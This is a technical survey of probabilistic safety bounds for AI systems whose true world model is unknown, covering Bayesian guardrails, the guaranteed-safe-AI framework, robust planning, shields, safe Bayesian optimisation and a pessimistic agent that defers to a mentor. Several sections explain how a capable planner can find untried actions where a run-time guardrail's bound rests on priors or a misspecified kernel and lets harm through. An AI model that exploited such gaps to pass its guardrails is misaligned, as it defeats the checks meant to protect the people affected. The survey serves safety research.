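# Probabilistic safety bounds when the true world model is unknown

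## World models, posteriors and what a safety bound promises

A probabilistic safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. Jet engines and nuclear reactors already have to meet such standards, and engineers can calculate the probabilities because they understand the machines and the conditions of use. For AI systems in open-ended settings, nobody has a complete and trusted description of cause and effect. One family of proposals tries to get a bound without one. The system keeps many candidate descriptions of the world, weighs each by the evidence, and refuses an action, or hands the decision to a human, when a candidate that still looks credible predicts harm.

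Most of these proposals pair a planner with a guardrail. The planner searches for actions that score well on some objective, and the guardrail checks each proposed action at run time and blocks it when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Even a planner that is not hostile can cause trouble, because a capable one will find actions that no person or machine has ever taken, while the guardrail's evidence comes only from past events. An action is *far from the data* when it is so unlike the observed ones that the data do not determine which description of the world correctly predicts its results. The main question for every proposal in this field is what happens to the bound for such actions.

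### Weighing candidate worlds by the evidence

A world model, which some papers call a "theory", is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the system's action. For example, a system that runs the pumps of a waterworks might have one world model in which the old pipes tolerate any pressure the pumps can produce, and another in which they burst above a certain pressure. For a proposed pump setting, each model assigns probabilities to the next gauge readings and to a burst main.

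Since nobody knows which model is right, the system holds a list of them with a weight on each. The weight before any data is the *prior*. When observations arrive, each model earns a score equal to the probability it had given to those observations, and statisticians call that score the *likelihood*. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the weights again add up to one, and the result is the *posterior*. This is Bayes' rule. For a world model M and data D:

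P(M | D) = P(M) × P(D | M) / Σ P(M′) × P(D | M′)

The sum in the denominator includes every model M′ on the list. Suppose the list has three models, A, B and C, with equal priors, and a year of gauge readings had probability 0.090 under A, 0.009 under B and 0.001 under C. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

Only ratios matter in this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes preserving certain ratios as the essence of updating. If new evidence fits two possibilities equally well, a person who began twice as confident in one of them should stay twice as confident in it. The same posterior can therefore come entirely from the priors. If the priors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and all three models predicted a year of readings equally well, the weights do not change. Someone who sees only the final weights cannot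 tell whether C has a weight of 0.01 because the evidence went against it or because the designer thought it unlikely from the start.

The choice of prior therefore matters, and philosophers disagree about how to make it. Some accept any coherent prior, while others require equal probabilities unless there is a reason to favor some hypotheses. AI proposals often give simpler hypotheses more weight instead. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests writing hypotheses as computer programs and giving a program L bits long a prior weight proportional to 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

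### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Much of the vocabulary for safety bounds of this sort comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components have to produce it:

- The *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
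- The *verifier* supplies the evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can audit.

In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked book of rules and the world model a collection of traffic scenarios, each with models of the other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check during the drive whether the scenario's assumptions still hold and pass control to a backup if they do not.

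The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The guarantee may be a proof, a probabilistic bound or an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only in the limit of more data or computation. The purest case would be a formal proof about a single world model that everyone trusts, but the proposals of interest here use many world models, learned from data, and a bound that holds with some stated probability or only eventually. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9 and convergence in the limit at level 6. They ask for level 8 or above where the guarantee has to be strong. They grade world models separately from 0 to 5, with a learned distribution over causal models at level 2, or level 3 if human experts fully audit the models.

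Under the definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution about them. Otherwise, a guarantee could be valid relative to the world model without applying to the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex for such a model. They argue that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate modelling is possible. This second reply seems weaker than it first appears, because it only supports the existence of an accurate model somewhere, perhaps inside the planner, and the guardrail needs to have it too.

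The remaining reply is to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this bound is about 0.37. The arithmetic is correct, but someone has to estimate ε, and an error rate measured in ordinary operation applies only to those conditions, which a planner can leave in one move.

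None of this is yet engineering practice for the most capable systems. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that followed a conference of more than a hundred participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that existing techniques could not give strong assurances about frontier systems. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a programme in 2024 that aimed to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 the programme had changed course, moving £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that it did so because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

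### Posterior average against worst case

A list of weighted world models does not yet give a verdict on an action. Each model has its own *harm probability*, the probability under that model that the action violates the safety specification in the situation at hand. The guardrail has to turn many such numbers into one. Return to models A, B and C with the posterior weights from before, and let the planner propose an action about which they disagree:

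| World model | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.0080 |

The *posterior average* is the sum of the last column, 0.0215. The worst case is 0.80, from model C. Suppose the guardrail blocks anything above a threshold of 0.06. With the same models and data, it would allow the action if it used the posterior average, which is well below the threshold, and block it if it used the worst case.

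A reasonable argument for using the average is that, if the weights are right, it gives the frequency of harm to expect over many situations like this one. An insurer covering a thousand waterworks would want this number. In a thousand such situations, A would be true in 900 and account for 9 harms, B would add 4.5 and C another 8, for a total of 21.5.

But only one model is true for a town with one waterworks, and if it is C, the real harm probability is about 37 times what the guardrail calculated. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions amounts to a vote, which works as long as the correct member is not in the minority. To be certain of not underestimating the harm, one has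 to use the highest prediction of harm from any member.

Some possible world model will predict disaster from any action, so a guardrail that considered every model and blocked an action whenever one predicted disaster would block everything. The worst case is therefore taken only over a *credible set*, the world models whose posterior weight is above a chosen cut-off. The choice of cut-off can decide whether an action is allowed. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes model C, so the worst-case estimate of harm falls to 0.05 and the action is allowed, whereas a cut-off of 0.005 keeps C in the set and the action is blocked. *Pessimism* means choosing the action whose worst result across the credible set is best. Its persistent drawback is *over-caution*, the rejection of safe actions because some credible model predicts harm.

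The definition of guaranteed safe AI leaves open whether to average over world models or take the worst case. A distribution over world models supports either calculation. A set of models has no weights to average with, so the worst case is the natural thing to compute.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

Theorems in this field typically have the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most b." Here b limits the chance that the action causes harm, and δ limits the chance that the true harm probability exceeds b.

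The second probability comes from random variation in the data. If the same true world model generated the observation record many times, the records would differ, and each would give its own posterior and its own value of b. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of the records, b is no lower than the true harm probability. In the others, the record is misleading. For example, C might be true while the gauges happen to behave as A predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds in this sense.

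This claim is easily confused with another, which concerns the data actually observed. In the three-model example, the harm probability is at most 0.05 with posterior probability 0.99, because A and B together hold 0.99 of the posterior weight. This second claim keeps the data fixed and lets the world model vary. It summarises the system's beliefs, so any error in the prior carries over to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), for example, explicitly states its guarantee relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

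Suppose δ is 0.05 and the guardrail admits an action only if b is at most 0.06. If we assume that a misleading record always leads to disaster, the overall chance of harm from an admitted action is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06, or about 0.107. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces this bound only to about 0.051, because the bound cannot fall below δ. Reducing it much further requires a smaller δ.

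A safety bound can hold for each action separately or for all actions at once, and the difference matters when a planner chooses the action. Suppose each of a thousand candidate actions has a bound that fails with probability up to 0.05. On average, as many as fifty of these bounds may be too low. An action picked at random would seldom be one of those fifty, but a planner searches for high-scoring actions among those that pass the safety check, so it may select a dangerous action whose bound is too low. If the bounds instead hold for all actions at once, with a single δ, the planner can find such an action only when the records are misleading, and δ already covers that case.

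Even when the probability of harm from each action is bounded, the probability of at least one harm can become high over a long series of actions. If twenty independent actions each have a 0.06 probability of causing harm, the probability that at least one of them does is 0.71.

Setting b to 1 for every action satisfies the promise, so the promise alone does not make a guardrail useful. It also assumes that the specification captures what people mean by harm and that the computer has worked out the posterior correctly, which it can only approximate for any rich list of world models. According to Bengio, an approximation that includes an implausible hypothesis only makes the system too cautious, whereas one that misses a plausible hypothesis can make it confidently wrong about harm. Sampling from the approximation will not reveal the omission, because the approximation hardly ever generates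 the missing hypothesis.

### Realizability

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true world model is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Game theorists use a related term when they say that a prior contains a "grain of truth". *Misspecification* means that realizability fails because none of the hypotheses is true.

A model with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule updates a prior only by multiplying it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the standard result that if a mixture of hypotheses contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true model a positive prior, its predictions of future observations converge to the true probabilities.

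A system cannot tell from its posterior whether the assumption holds. Suppose the waterworks system had listed only A and B, and C was the truth. The weights on A and B would still add up to one, and the worst case over the list would be 0.05 when the real figure was 0.80. Testing against the data does not always settle this either. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives an example with two worlds. In the first, a new coin toss decides the answer each time a question is asked. In the second, each question has a fixed answer that was chosen at random beforehand. A hypothesis that gives every answer a probability of one half is exactly true in the first world and badly wrong in the second. Yet if there are so many questions that none comes up twice in the data, the two worlds produce records that look the same. Asking the same question several times would reveal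 the difference, where the world permits that.

The obvious remedy is to include every computer program among the hypotheses, which covers any world that a program can describe. Bengio is confident that such a space contains a correct explanation, or at least one that a human could conceive. That is a weaker claim than realizability, and the difference matters if the danger is something nobody has conceived. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises another difficulty with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that plans over all computable worlds. Such an agent has to be far bigger than the environment it reasons about, whereas a real system is a small part of its environment. The paper also points out that AIXI's predictions have bounded loss even without realizability, but the existing results on the quality of its actions need that assumption. A research programme called infra-Bayesianism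 tries to obtain guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true.

### Two models and an untried action

Even if realizability holds, the question about planners remains. Suppose the waterworks has run for years at pressures up to 5 bar. The planner finds that 9 bar would serve the whole town with half the pumps, and proposes it. The list contains two world models, one of which is true. They make identical predictions at every pressure up to 5 bar, but at 9 bar the probability of harm is 0.01 under the *mild* model and 0.80 under the *severe* model.

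Each day's readings therefore have the same likelihood under both models, so the ratio of the models' weights would keep its prior value even after ten more years at 5 bar. The convergence result for realizable priors doesn't help, because it covers only the observations the system will actually receive. A system that stays at 5 bar can predict all of those perfectly without learning what happens at 9 bar.

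The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes between rival theories that current evidence cannot tell apart and those that no possible evidence could. The pipe models are of the first kind, since one day at 9 bar would tell them apart, though it might also burst the main. Bengio describes a causal version of the problem, in which even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models if the data do not cover all possible interventions, that is, deliberate changes to the system.

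If the guardrail compares the posterior average with the threshold of 0.06, its decision on the proposal depends on the prior weight of the severe model. At a weight of 0.05 the average is 0.0495 and the action passes. At 0.10 the average is 0.089 and the guardrail blocks it. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.063, and observations below 5 bar can't show whether the weight should be above or below that value. For this action, the average therefore reflects the designer's opinion about old pipes, even though it looks like a measurement.

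A worst-case guardrail blocks the action for as long as the severe model stays in the credible set. If the severe model is true, this is the right decision. If the mild model is true, the town never gets the better arrangement, because blocking the action also prevents the data that could remove the severe model from the set. In this simple case the bound never understates the harm, but it stays valid by having the guardrail block the action.

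The problem would arise occasionally with a cautious human operator, but a capable planner can make it routine, since its value lies largely in finding what people have not tried. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that powerful AI systems are likely to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that designers should assume from the start that conditions will shift away from those in the data.

More observation of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement about 9 bar. The system could instead test that pressure on an expendable length of pipe, if there is one and it resembles the rest. Or it could hand the decision to a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy that may know something about the pipes that the gauges have never shown.

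## Small systems: Bayesian robust planning and Gaussian-process exploration

Two kinds of method already compute worst-case bounds like this. Robust planning applies to systems whose states can be listed in a table, and safe exploration with Gaussian processes applies to machines with a few adjustable settings. Both work without the true world model, but they rely on an assumption about how untried actions relate to tried ones. Because the systems are small, one can work out how much of the bound comes from that assumption.

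### Planning against the worst transition probabilities

A *Markov decision process* has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities p(s′), the chance that this action leads to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy picks an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward, usually with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step into the future. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the values of later states.

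Usually someone has to estimate the probabilities from records, and small errors can change the best policy a great deal. Iyengar (2005) therefore attached a whole set of transition probabilities to each state and action, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In such a *robust* Markov decision process, the value of a state satisfies

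v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

where P(s, a) is the set for that state and action. This is pessimism in tabular form. Suppose an action pays 10 if the water main holds and 0 if it bursts, and the set allows any burst probability from 0.01 to 0.20. The robust value is 8, so the planner prefers a sure payment of 9. With a single estimate of 0.05 it would have valued the gamble at 9.5 and taken it.

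The same recursion can bound the probability of harm over a fixed number of steps. If the first entry into a harmful state has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost equals that probability. The maximum expected cost over the sets is then an upper bound on the probability of harm for every process in them.

*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, treats the problem as a game against an opponent called nature, which picks the probabilities. The game seems hard to solve if nature must pick one table of probabilities and keep it, but if nature may pick again at every step, a backward recursion solves it with almost no extra computation. The second game's worst case is at least as bad as the first's, so its answer is still a valid bound for the first. Iyengar's version needs a condition called *rectangularity*, under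 which nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for another. This makes the bound more pessimistic, since every pipe in town can be at its worst at once, even if no single cause could do that.

### Sets from a posterior, and the action nobody has tried

The guarantee depends on how well the sets are chosen. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives them from an observation history, as a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build them from a Bayesian posterior instead. For each state and action, they draw the smallest ball around the posterior mean of the transition probabilities that leaves out less than δ/(SA) of the posterior probability, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Summing over all SA pairs shows that the true transition probabilities lie outside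 at least one ball with posterior probability below δ. If they lie inside every ball, the worst case at each step is no better than the truth, and working backwards through the steps extends this to the total value. So with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true value is at least its robust value.

This is a posterior probability, so any error in the prior affects it. The size of the effect depends on how often anyone has tried the action. A common prior for the transition probabilities from a given state and action is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary past observations. If the prior has αⱼ imaginary transitions to state j and the data contain nⱼ real ones, the posterior is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters αⱼ + nⱼ. When nobody has tried the action in that state, every nⱼ is zero and the posterior equals the prior.

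In a simple version of the waterworks example, the only outcomes are burst and no burst, and the prior on the burst probability is uniform at each pressure. After 1,000 harmless days at 5 bar, the 95% credible set for the burst probability runs from 0 to about 0.003. At 9 bar, which nobody has tried, it runs from 0.025 to 0.975. A worst-case guardrail with a threshold of 0.06 therefore allows 5 bar and blocks 9 bar, whatever the true condition of the pipes. Bringing the worst case at 9 bar below 0.06 would take 48 harmless trials at that pressure, which the guardrail prevents.

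A more confident prior removes the obstacle, but the action can then pass on the designer's assumptions alone. If the designer starts each pressure with an imaginary record of one burst and 99 harmless days, the credible set for 9 bar ends at about 0.03 and the action passes without any observations.

Petrik and Russell also compute a set without a prior, using a standard inequality about sample averages. Its radius is √((2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ)), where n is the number of observations of that state and action. Two probability distributions are at most 2 apart in the distance they use, so with 5 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the set contains every possible distribution until the fifth observation. Shrinking the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,750 observations of that state and action. With no observations, the worst case is that the action always leads to the worst possible next state.

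Data from one action can inform estimates about another if the prior links them. In Petrik and Russell's inventory problem, a single unknown number, average demand, governs the transitions, and the Bayesian sets are much tighter than the prior-free ones. This link is reasonable for inventories because demand probably does not depend on how full the shelf is. For old pipes, a prior that linked behavior at 5 bar to behavior at 9 bar would assume the claim in dispute.

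The experiments show that these bounds are cautious even when the data cover every state. The target was a 5% rate of overestimated policy values, but the Bayesian sets produced 0%. A refined method, which protects only the value estimates the chosen policy uses, reached 5% in a one-step problem but 0% in the full decision problems. Each dataset for the full problems had the same number of samples from every state. No state was far from the data, so the experiments do not test how the method would perform with a planner that seeks out such states.

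### Shields

A *shield* restricts which actions an agent can take in a Markov decision process. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) compute each available action's risk, meaning the probability of reaching an unsafe state after that action if all later choices are as safe as possible. The shield allows an action only if its risk, multiplied by a strictness factor c between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. If c is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 0.01, an action with a risk of 0.02 is allowed and one with a risk of 0.03 is not.

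The rule is relative, so it always allows at least one action. But when the safest action has a risk of 0.40, the shield also allows an action with a risk of 0.80.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where being unsafe means being caught by a ghost. They estimated how ghosts move from counts in small mazes and looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost, the learner won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. In a 17-by-10 maze with three ghosts, it won 1% without the shield and 7% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Ten steps is too short a horizon to avoid being surrounded, but a longer one would have required more computation and let errors in the learned ghost model accumulate.

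Even with a perfectly known process, this kind of shield does not bound the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a risk limit of 0.1 in which the shield allows two successive actions that together exceed the limit. The paper also proves that no shield can both keep the total risk below a limit and allow every safe policy. The proof uses a coin toss that leads to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one, and a risk limit of 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is safe by this standard, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to cause harm. Because the shield observes only the room the agent has reached, it cannot stop the unsafe policy without also interfering with one of the safe ones. The paper's own shields keep track of the history and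 guarantee the limit, but they block some safe policies.

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities, or at least those relevant to safety, are known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a strong assumption that most shielding methods make. For example, the ghost model sets the probability of each move to its observed frequency, so a move that no ghost made in training gets probability zero, and the shield does not protect against it.

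Recent shields use intervals instead of single estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each transition probability, and proves that a shield built for the resulting robust process is sound for the unknown one. The 95% interval for the burst probability runs from 0 to 1 before any trials, and from 0 to about 0.004 after 1,000 trials without a burst. No amount of data brings the upper end to exactly zero, so data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, then 1,000 trials without a burst practically rule out bursts at the pressure tested, but not at 9 bar.

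Another option is to specify in advance which transitions are possible and treat only their probabilities as unknown, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This again assumes realizability, because the specified transitions have to include the burst main.

### Safe exploration with a Gaussian process

In a table, 5.0 and 5.1 bar are unrelated entries unless someone links them. For a machine with continuous settings, it is natural to assume that similar settings give similar results. A *Gaussian process* expresses this assumption as a prior over functions, each of which is a world model that assigns a score to every setting. A *kernel* k(a, a′) gives the covariance of the scores at two settings, which normally falls as the settings move apart. After some measurements, the posterior at each setting is a bell curve with mean μ and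 standard deviation σ.

SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, uses this posterior as a guardrail. A setting is safe if its true score is at least a threshold h. The algorithm forms the interval μ ± βσ, where β controls the width, and uses the lower end as the worst case. It starts from a few settings known to be safe. In the original rule, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

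lower end at x − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where L is a known limit on how steeply the score can change. Among the safe settings, the algorithm considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tests the one with the widest interval. The measurement narrows the intervals nearby, so the safe set can grow outwards step by step.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise, the true function stays inside the interval at every setting and every step. The bound must hold for all settings at once because a planner chooses among them. This guarantee requires the true function to belong to the class of functions the kernel generates. It also requires a known upper limit on the function's *norm* in that class, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more irregular. The correct β is the sum of this limit and a term for the noise.

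In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test on a real robot, a small four-rotor Parrot drone. They tuned two parameters of the controller that moves it sideways, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly crash it. Each trial was a five-second, one-metre change of position. They dropped the steepness limit L and declared a combination safe whenever the lower end of its own interval, with β = 2, was above the threshold. Starting from a poor but stable controller, they found a much better one within 30 trials, none of which fell below the threshold.

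Without the safety rule, an ordinary optimiser would have started at the corner of the range where uncertainty was greatest, and the controller there is unstable. That corner is the point farthest from the data, about 0.71 from the starting point, or 14 times the 0.05 over which Berkenkamp and colleagues expected performance to change substantially. The safety rule kept the search away from it. The experiment was small, so it provides limited evidence about failure rates. Even 30 independent successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, and these trials were not independent. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a follow-up, separated the safety conditions from the performance score and tuned the drone for different flying speeds.

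### How uncertainty grows with distance

The size of the interval far from the data follows from a short calculation. Take the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single noiseless measurement y. At distance d from that measurement, the posterior is

μ(d) = y · exp(−d²/2)
σ(d) = √(1 − exp(−d²))

The standard deviation is 0.47 at d = 0.5, 0.80 at d = 1 and 1.00 at d = 3. By d = 3 the posterior is practically the same as the prior, as it is for an untried action in a table.

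Now let the safety threshold be 0, the measurement y = 2, and β = 2. The fourth column below shows the resulting intervals. The last column shows the results if the designer instead uses the kernel exp(−d²/(2·5²)), which increases the *length scale*, the distance over which scores remain similar, from 1 to 5.

| Distance | Mean, scale 1 | Std. deviation, scale 1 | Interval, scale 1 | Interval, scale 5 |
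|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.82 to 2.71 | 1.79 to 2.19 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 to 2.80 | 1.56 to 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 | 0.57 to 2.77 |

With a length scale of 1, the guardrail approves settings up to a distance of about 0.83 and blocks everything beyond. With a length scale of 5, it approves the setting at distance 3 by a clear margin. If the correct length scale is 1, the true score at that setting has a 0.49 probability of being below the threshold, and the interval computed with a length scale of 5 misses the true score about 71% of the time instead of the intended 5% or so.

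A single measurement cannot reveal the mistake because it is equally probable under both kernels. More measurements would help if the function behaves the same way everywhere. But if a pipe responds smoothly up to 5 bar and bursts at 8, years of data from pressures up to 5 bar would favour a long length scale. Fitting the kernel to those data would then make the guardrail more confident in its wrong prediction at 9 bar.

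A less obvious weakness remains even with the correct kernel. Far from the data, the interval widens only to the prior interval, here −2 to 2. If the threshold were −3 instead of 0, the drone's version of the rule would approve every setting based on the prior alone.

### When the kernel or the norm is wrong

Several recent experiments have run into these problems. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which is about tuning radio antennas, a longer length scale widened the region the algorithm classified as safe and raised the risk of choosing unsafe settings. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) attributes most of its safety violations in a ground-robot experiment to poorly chosen Gaussian-process parameters.

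Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt can try unsafe settings even when the kernel is exactly right. Computing β properly requires the norm, but every implementation they knew of used a fixed number such as 2 or 3. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe setting. When they used the proper formula with the true norm and δ = 0.01, no runs did, but 1,338 did when they set the norm to 2.5, a quarter of its true value. In a separate test, the β = 2 interval failed to contain the true function across its whole domain for an average of 27% of datasets. The measurements in that test came from only a quarter of the domain.

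Guessing a large value for the norm can make the intervals so wide that exploration stops altogether, and nobody has a good way to judge how large a guess is large enough. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that algorithms relying on such a norm cannot currently be ensured safe in practice.

Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process to choose what to test but not to check safety. If the score cannot change faster than L per unit of distance and the noise never exceeds E, then after a measurement y, every setting closer than (y − E − h)/L is safe. This holds with certainty for any kernel. An engineer can often infer something about L from physics, which is an advantage over the norm. But the score has to obey the limit everywhere, including at unmeasured settings, and a main that bursts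 suddenly would violate it. Estimating L from data would require trials that must be safe before L is known.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the norm during the run. At each step they generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, compute their norms and use one of the largest as the estimate. They prove that the algorithm is safe with high probability, and they used it on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. In effect, this is a new prior over functions. If the true function is unusually irregular in a region without measurements, the random functions may not reflect that irregularity.

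Another response is to accept that the kernel is wrong and widen the interval. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) assumes that the true function is within ε of some function in the kernel's class, and adds a term proportional to ε to the interval. Its theorem limits lost reward, not harm, though a similar term could presumably be added to a safety rule. But the error bound ε has to hold at every setting, so someone must already know how wrong the model can be far from the data.

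*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that corrects β from experience, widening the interval whenever the observed rate of violations exceeds a chosen level. The method does not need the right kernel, but it corrects β only after violations happen. At a level of 5%, a hundred trials may include five unsafe ones. That rate is tolerable when a violation means a dropped phone call, but the method is useless when the first violation destroys the plant.

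### Larger systems

The size of the problem is a separate difficulty. The drone's 10,000 combinations came from 100 values for each of two numbers; ten numbers at the same resolution would give 10²⁰. Fiedler and colleagues have a variant of LoSBO that avoids the grid, and Tokmak and colleagues divide the space into local regions. Jansen and colleagues could build the Pac-Man shield only because they removed everything irrelevant to safety, which cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², and then analysed small parts of it independently.

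*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers robots and other systems with unknown dynamics. It states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the dynamics, so it assumes a class of models that contains the true dynamics and is informative enough to certify at least one policy from the start. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which applies the worst-case principle to far more general environments, relies on a mentor instead of such an initial policy.

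Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives an example of what can go wrong at larger scale. A delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse, then finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The plan is dangerous unless a verifier marks the route as uncertified. A tabular model would mark it automatically because its count for the route would be zero, but a neural world model keeps no such count. Delgrange proposes that the agent continually estimate where its model is reliable. Current methods do this only conservatively, and they often assume that the data already cover the states that matter.

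## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with a mentor

Robust planning needs roughly correct transition probabilities for every state, including states a safe system should never enter. Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that collecting the data to estimate them means observing the failures the plan is supposed to prevent. Their agent instead applies pessimism to entire world models and leaves exploration to a mentor.

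The agent is a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, and the same situation may never come up twice, so a table of states and actions would be of little use. Instead, a world model can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's list of world models may be countably infinite, but it must include the true one, which Cohen and Hutter call μ. This assumption is called realizability.

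### How the agent chooses an action

The agent first updates its posterior and ranks the world models by weight. It then adds models to its credible set, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. For the earlier models A, B and C, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a β of 0.95 gives a set containing A and B, and a β of 0.995 adds C. The models left out have a combined weight below 1 − β.

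The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, as in a Markov decision process, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the credible set, and that worst-case value is called the *pessimistic value*.

Suppose the waterworks earns 0.60 at 5 bar under every model. At 9 bar it would earn 0.90 if the main holds and nothing if it bursts. The expected value of moving to 9 bar is 0.89 under the mild model, which has a burst probability of 0.01, and 0.18 under the severe model, which has a burst probability of 0.80. If their posterior weights are 0.90 and 0.10, an agent with β = 0.85 considers only the mild model and raises the pressure. An agent with β = 0.95 considers both models and stays at 5 bar, which has a pessimistic value of 0.60.

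A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it learns by sometimes deferring to a mentor. Besides its world models, it keeps a list of mentor models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights, and calculates the value of behaving like that mentor in that world. If this value exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, the mentor chooses the next action.

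The random number might be uniform between 0 and 2. If the sampled pair has a value of 0.80 and the pessimistic value is 0.60, the agent defers when the number is below 0.20, which happens with probability 10%. Drawing from the posterior in this way is called Thompson sampling. It gives unlikely but attractive possibilities an occasional trial, which in this case the mentor carries out.

The agent also defers whenever the pessimistic value is 0, meaning that for every policy some credible model predicts no reward. To prevent this from happening forever, the designers must keep every reward they give above some small positive number, so that a reward of zero occurs only in the agent's hypotheses.

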